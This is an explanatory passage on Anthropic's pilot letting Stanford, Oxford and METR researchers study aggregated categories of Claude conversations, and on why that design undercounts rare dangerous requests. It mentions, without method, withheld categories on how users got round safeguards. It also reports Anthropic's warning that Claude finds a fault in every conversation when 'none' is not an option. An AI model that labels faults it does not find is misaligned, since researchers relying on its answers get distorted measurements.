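Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) describes a pilot that tested one way of giving such access to teams from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR. Each team designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the Anthropic Insights tool grouped the answers into categories. The researchers received the categories and their sizes but never saw the conversations.

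The agreements let Anthropic review the work only for users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, confidential business information and accuracy. The teams could publish findings that Anthropic disliked. But Anthropic chose groups it already had relationships with, paid for the analysis and made the final decision about which data to share.

Stanford studied how people work with Claude, Oxford studied how they feel while using it, and METR studied how much time it saves programmers. None of the three teams set out to measure dangerous requests, but Oxford's early results show that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed, which fits the evidence that many people retry.

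Anthropic shared most of the categories that revealed breaches of its rules, but withheld those that described how users had got round the safeguards rather than what they had asked for. This is sensible for publication, but an independent estimate of *b* would need the withheld material. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that the categories the company edited or removed covered between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study.

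The tool's privacy protections make it bad at counting rare misuse. It drops any category with too few users or conversations, so if only a handful of people asked about pathogens, their conversations would be missing from the results. A group at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results and failed, but Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum category size substantially. The samples are also too small. If one conversation in a million were a serious request for help with a weapon, a sample of 250,000 would have only about a 22% chance of containing one.

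The samples also left out business plans and customers who connect their own software to Claude, and so missed many of the resellers and automated attacks described earlier. For more common kinds of misuse, the categories might overstate the problem. Anthropic warns that Claude will find a fault in every conversation if the question doesn't let it answer "none", and that the tool's instructions slightly favour descriptions that make harmful behaviour clear. The researchers can't read the conversations, so they can't check this directly.

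An audit of dangerous requests would need a different design. Outside reviewers could work on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement, choose a random sample of conversations from each band of detector scores, read them, and publish only the totals and error rates. More people would then see private messages, so the sample should be no larger than the estimate requires. The audit could also be expensive. Anthropic found even its more limited pilot slow and expensive to run, and has not yet decided how far to expand the programme.
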